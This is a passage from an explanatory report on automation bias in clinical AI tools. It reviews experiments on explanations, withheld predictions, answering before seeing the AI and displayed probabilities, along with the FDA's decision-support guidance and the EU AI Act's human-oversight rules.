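The way the researchers created the errors could also have made the heatmaps look more useful than they are. They altered the categories, but the heatmaps probably still came from the unaltered model. If so, a heatmap might have contradicted the altered category and revealed the error. When a real model makes a mistake, its heatmap reflects the same faulty reasoning. Jabbour's experiment is a better guide because it was much larger, assigned explanations at random and used models that were themselves biased.

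For a risk score, an explanation would more naturally be a list of the measurements that raised it. A doctor could use the list to spot a mistyped breathing rate, but not a badly chosen cut-off or a model that had become inaccurate at that hospital. The doctor might also count a measurement twice, by treating "high urine albumin" as a further reason for concern when the score already included it. Neither experiment tested such a list.

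### Hiding predictions that are likely to be wrong

Software can also withhold predictions that are probably unreliable, as McLaughlin and Spiess suggested. This is called selective prediction. Researchers estimating its benefits usually assume that clinicians who see no prediction will decide as they would have without AI. In *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption with 259 American clinicians.

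As in the 2023 experiment, each clinician read nine descriptions of patients with respiratory failure and judged which of three conditions were contributing to it. They judged the first three cases without AI. For the other six, half the clinicians saw all of the AI's predictions. The other half saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of unreliable predictions, after confirming that they understood the message.

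The researchers themselves chose which predictions to hide, so that a poor detection method would not spoil the test. The hidden predictions were right only 10% of the time on average. The table compares clinicians' answers for the same set of conditions.

| | No AI | Wrong prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 66% | 56% | 64% |
| Missed, among patients with the condition | 39% | 44% | 46% |
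| Wrongly diagnosed, among patients without it | 27% | 43% | 21% |

Withholding the predictions brought accuracy almost back to its level without AI, but clinicians now wrongly diagnosed fewer patients and missed more diagnoses. Chance could explain the rise in missed diagnoses, but the 35% increase in missed treatments was statistically significant.

Whether withholding the prediction is an improvement depends on how much harm each type of error does. For 100 patients with a condition and 100 without it, withholding the prediction leads to seven more misses and six fewer wrong diagnoses than having no AI, so it is worse than no AI if a miss is at least as harmful as a wrong diagnosis. Compared with showing the wrong prediction, it leads to two more misses and 22 fewer wrong diagnoses, so it is better unless a miss is more than 11 times as harmful. These ratios are rough because the error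 rates have wide confidence intervals.

Jabbour and colleagues offer several explanations for the extra misses. Clinicians may have taken a withheld prediction to mean that the condition was absent, even though they had confirmed that it did not mean this. The predictions still shown may have drawn their attention to other diagnoses. Clinicians also rated cases with withheld predictions as slightly harder, and may have reasoned about them differently. The cases without AI always came first, so practice or tiredness could have contributed too.

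Withholding wrong predictions seemed to help nurse practitioners and physician assistants more than physicians. Wrong predictions lowered the accuracy of nurse practitioners and physician assistants by 21 points, and withholding those predictions restored 15 of them. Physicians lost 6 points and regained 4. The study was too small to test the difference between the groups.

Showing no label when the software is unsure could be a particular problem for risk labels, because on wards such as Stanford's, no label already means low risk. A nurse could not tell an uncertain score from a low one. A grey "not assessed" label would show the difference, but the message in the experiment was just as explicit and did not prevent the extra misses. The effect could be smaller with a tool that gives one label per patient, because there are no other predictions to draw attention away.

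### Deciding before seeing the AI

Clinicians who record their own judgement before seeing the AI's answer can't start from that answer, and they can compare it with their own. The most relevant test is *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), because its AI flagged findings using a cut-off, although the patients were dogs. Nineteen veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays. The AI gave each finding a confidence score and added a red triangle if the score was 60% or more.

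Eleven radiologists saw the scores and flags along with the X-ray. The other eight recorded a provisional answer before seeing the same scores and flags, and could then revise it. Radiologists who saw the AI output from the start reported a finding 24 percentage points more often when its score was just above 60% than when it was just below. The difference was 11 points for those who answered first.

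This result also bears on whether a category sways people more than the number behind it. All the radiologists could see the confidence score, and 59% and 60% are nearly the same, yet those who saw the AI from the start responded strongly to the flag. The flag's own effect was probably smaller than 24 points, though, because findings just above the cut-off apparently also looked more suspicious on the X-rays. Radiologists who answered first changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers after seeing the AI, so most of their 11-point jump must have been there before they saw it. Subtracting those 11 points leaves about 13 for the flag.

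The radiologists also had a reason to give the number little weight, since the instructions warned that it might not be a true probability. They might have given a well-calibrated risk more weight relative to the flag.

Answering before they saw the AI's answer made radiologists less likely to follow it, whether it was right or wrong. The first two rows of the table cover the findings on which experts were most likely to agree.

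| | AI shown at once | Own answer first |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |
| Accuracy on all findings | 91% | 90% |

Taken at face value, answering first raises accuracy by four points when the AI is wrong and lowers it by two when the AI is right. It would therefore improve overall accuracy only if the AI were wrong more than a third of the time, and the AI in this study was wrong about 6% of the time. These differences are all small enough to be due to chance, particularly since one group had only eight radiologists.

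Fogliato and colleagues found that radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's output did not take noticeably longer. But when they disagreed with the AI, they kept their own answer about 95% of the time. They were also less likely than the other radiologists to want a colleague's opinion, and they found the AI less useful. The AI's flags hardly affected either group on findings that needed urgent care, perhaps because radiologists already examined those more carefully.

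A larger randomised trial, *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), found a similar drawback to having physicians answer before consulting a chatbot. In the trial, 70 American physicians worked through written cases with a version of GPT-4. Those who consulted it from the start scored 85% on average and those who answered first scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, however, those who consulted it from the start scored 8.9 percentage points higher (95% interval 1.1 to 16). Physicians using only conventional resources scored 75%.

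The trial contained no planted errors, so it shows the drawbacks answering first can have but not how well it protects against AI errors. Physicians who answered first also pasted their answers into the chatbot, and the transcripts suggested that these influenced its supposedly independent analysis, which would make it less useful for catching errors. A risk model that uses only measurements from the patient's record cannot be influenced in this way.

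Pesapane's radiologists did little better when they judged cases before seeing the altered category. They changed a correct first answer to match it in 33.9% of cases, and they followed it in 36.1% of cases when it appeared first. These figures measure slightly different things, but they don't suggest that judging first offers strong protection.

Recording a judgement first would be easy for a test such as KidneyIntelX, because the doctor has to order it. The order form could include a field for the doctor's own estimate of the patient's five-year risk. That estimate would later show how far the label had changed the doctor's judgement, which the surveys of kidney tests did not measure. Recording a judgement first would be much harder on a ward, where the score keeps changing and an alert is supposed to reach staff who have not thought about the patient. It may also have a legal benefit,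 since mock jurors were more lenient towards a radiologist who had first read the scan without AI.

### Showing the probability, its uncertainty and the local record

The radiologist Thomas Dratsch, whose team tested how wrong categories affect mammogram readings, suggests showing users the probability of each output, according to Medical Xpress (2023). This would help clinicians distinguish a patient just above the cut-off from one far above it. A risk label could also come with a measure of uncertainty, to show whether a repeat test might give another label, and the hospital's own record of how often the label has been right. That record would show when a tool has become less accurate, as happened with the red alerts in Wigan.

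In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) found that a wrong probability can still mislead people. They had 20 radiology residents in Turkey read 15 invented breast imaging reports, each with an AI's estimate of the cancer risk as a percentage and a sentence interpreting it. Each resident saw some estimates that fitted the case and some that were wrong by 33 to 80 percentage points.

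| Residents | Right management, correct estimate | Right management, wrong estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Advanced | 90.7% | 89.3% |

Early-stage residents did much worse with wrong estimates. For cancers, where the wrong estimate was too low, their share of right decisions fell from 92% to 48%. Their typical confidence in the wrong estimates was 3 out of 5, so many seem to have followed estimates they partly doubted. Advanced residents, who had all completed a rotation in breast imaging, were hardly affected.

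The experiment had only ten residents at each level, and no group worked without AI. No group saw a category without a percentage, so the experiment can't show whether a label alone would have misled the residents more or less. It does show that adding a number isn't enough to protect inexperienced clinicians from very large errors. Similarly, in the veterinary study, a visible confidence score did not stop radiologists from responding to the flag.

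The nudge trial gives some support for telling clinicians how accurate a tool is, since its prompt included a benchmark figure. But a benchmark measures average performance on a standard set of questions, not how often a high-risk label has been right at a particular hospital. None of these experiments showed a local event rate or a measure of uncertainty beside a risk label. The main argument for showing them is that clinicians need this information to decide how much a label should change their judgment.

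A hospital's own record of how often alerts are right needs to cover enough patients to be useful. If about 39% of 50 red alerts were right, the hospital can only estimate that the true rate is between about 26% and 53%. With 400 alerts, the range narrows to about 34% to 44%. The hospital would also have to explain to staff that an alert can look wrong because treatment prevented the predicted outcome. Otherwise, staff might start ignoring a tool that works.

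### How the US rules treat risk scores

In 2016, the US Congress excluded some clinical decision support software from the legal definition of a medical device, so the FDA does not regulate it as one. To be excluded, software must meet four criteria. It must not analyse medical images or signals, and it must work from ordinary medical information about the patient or from sources such as guidelines. It must support a health professional's decision rather than direct it (Criterion 3). The professional must also be able to review the basis for the software's recommendations independently, so that they do not rely primarily on those recommendations (Criterion 4).

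The FDA published guidance on these criteria on 28 September 2022, according to Katten's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh*. The FDA issued a revision on 6 January 2026 and reissued it on 29 January as *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The guidance is not legally binding, but it shows companies which products the FDA intends to regulate.

| | 2022 guidance | 2026 guidance |
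|---|---|---|
| Risk score for a specific disease | Failed Criterion 3, so the software was a device | A single specific output still fails Criterion 3, but the FDA may choose not to enforce the device rules |
| Urgent decisions | Counted against software under Criteria 3 and 4 | Count only under Criterion 4 |
| Automation bias | A reason for the limits in Criterion 3 | Discussed under Criterion 4 |

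The FDA will not enforce the device rules if only one output is clinically appropriate and the software meets all the other criteria. One example is software that predicts a patient's future risk of cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. The FDA would still regulate the same software if it predicted an event in the next 24 hours.

Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* explains why urgent tools still can't escape regulation, although many readers thought the change to Criterion 3 allowed it. In a public briefing, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), an FDA official confirmed that the 24-hour example fails Criterion 4, which the software must meet to benefit from the FDA's leniency.

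Whether a hospital tool counts as a device under this guidance therefore depends largely on how soon the predicted event would happen. An index that warns of an emergency within hours appears to be a device, while Duke's 30-day readmission score is closer to the examples the FDA does not regulate. Software that reads mammograms is still a device because it analyses images, as is software that turns the raw signal of a blood test into a result.

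The FDA guidance defines automation bias much as researchers do, and includes both commission and omission errors. According to the guidance, the bias increases when people have to act urgently, because they lack time to consider other information. That is a sensible reason for caution, but the evidence for it is limited. The FDA cites only one 2004 conference paper, and Goddard's later review found hardly any support for it.

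For software to meet Criterion 4, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling explain its purpose, the data it uses, how its makers developed it and how well it did in validation studies. The output should also identify missing or corrupted data, which could help a nurse catch a mistyped breathing rate. But clinicians may not check a recommendation even when they have the means to, as the prescribing experiment showed.

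### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. The article also names automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, and requires that overseers be able to remain aware of it, particularly when the system gives information or recommendations for human decisions. A separate article requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

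Medical AI counts as high-risk if it is a medical device or a safety component of one, and if EU device law requires an independent body to assess the product before sale. Most software that informs diagnosis or treatment needs such an assessment, so many tools that produce risk labels would count as high-risk. A simple device that its maker can certify alone would not be high-risk under this rule.

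Article 14 does not require makers to show that their designs reduce automation bias. A warning and a training session might meet its awareness requirement, but awareness seems to protect clinicians only weakly, since wrong advice still misled the trained physicians in Pakistan. A stricter rule could require makers to test their products with planted errors and report how many of the errors clinicians catch.

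As adopted, the Act applies these requirements to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing that date to as late as 2 August 2028. A month later, it proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act where Article 14 would no longer apply to them directly. Manufacturers and hospitals should check the latest text before relying on the 2027 date.
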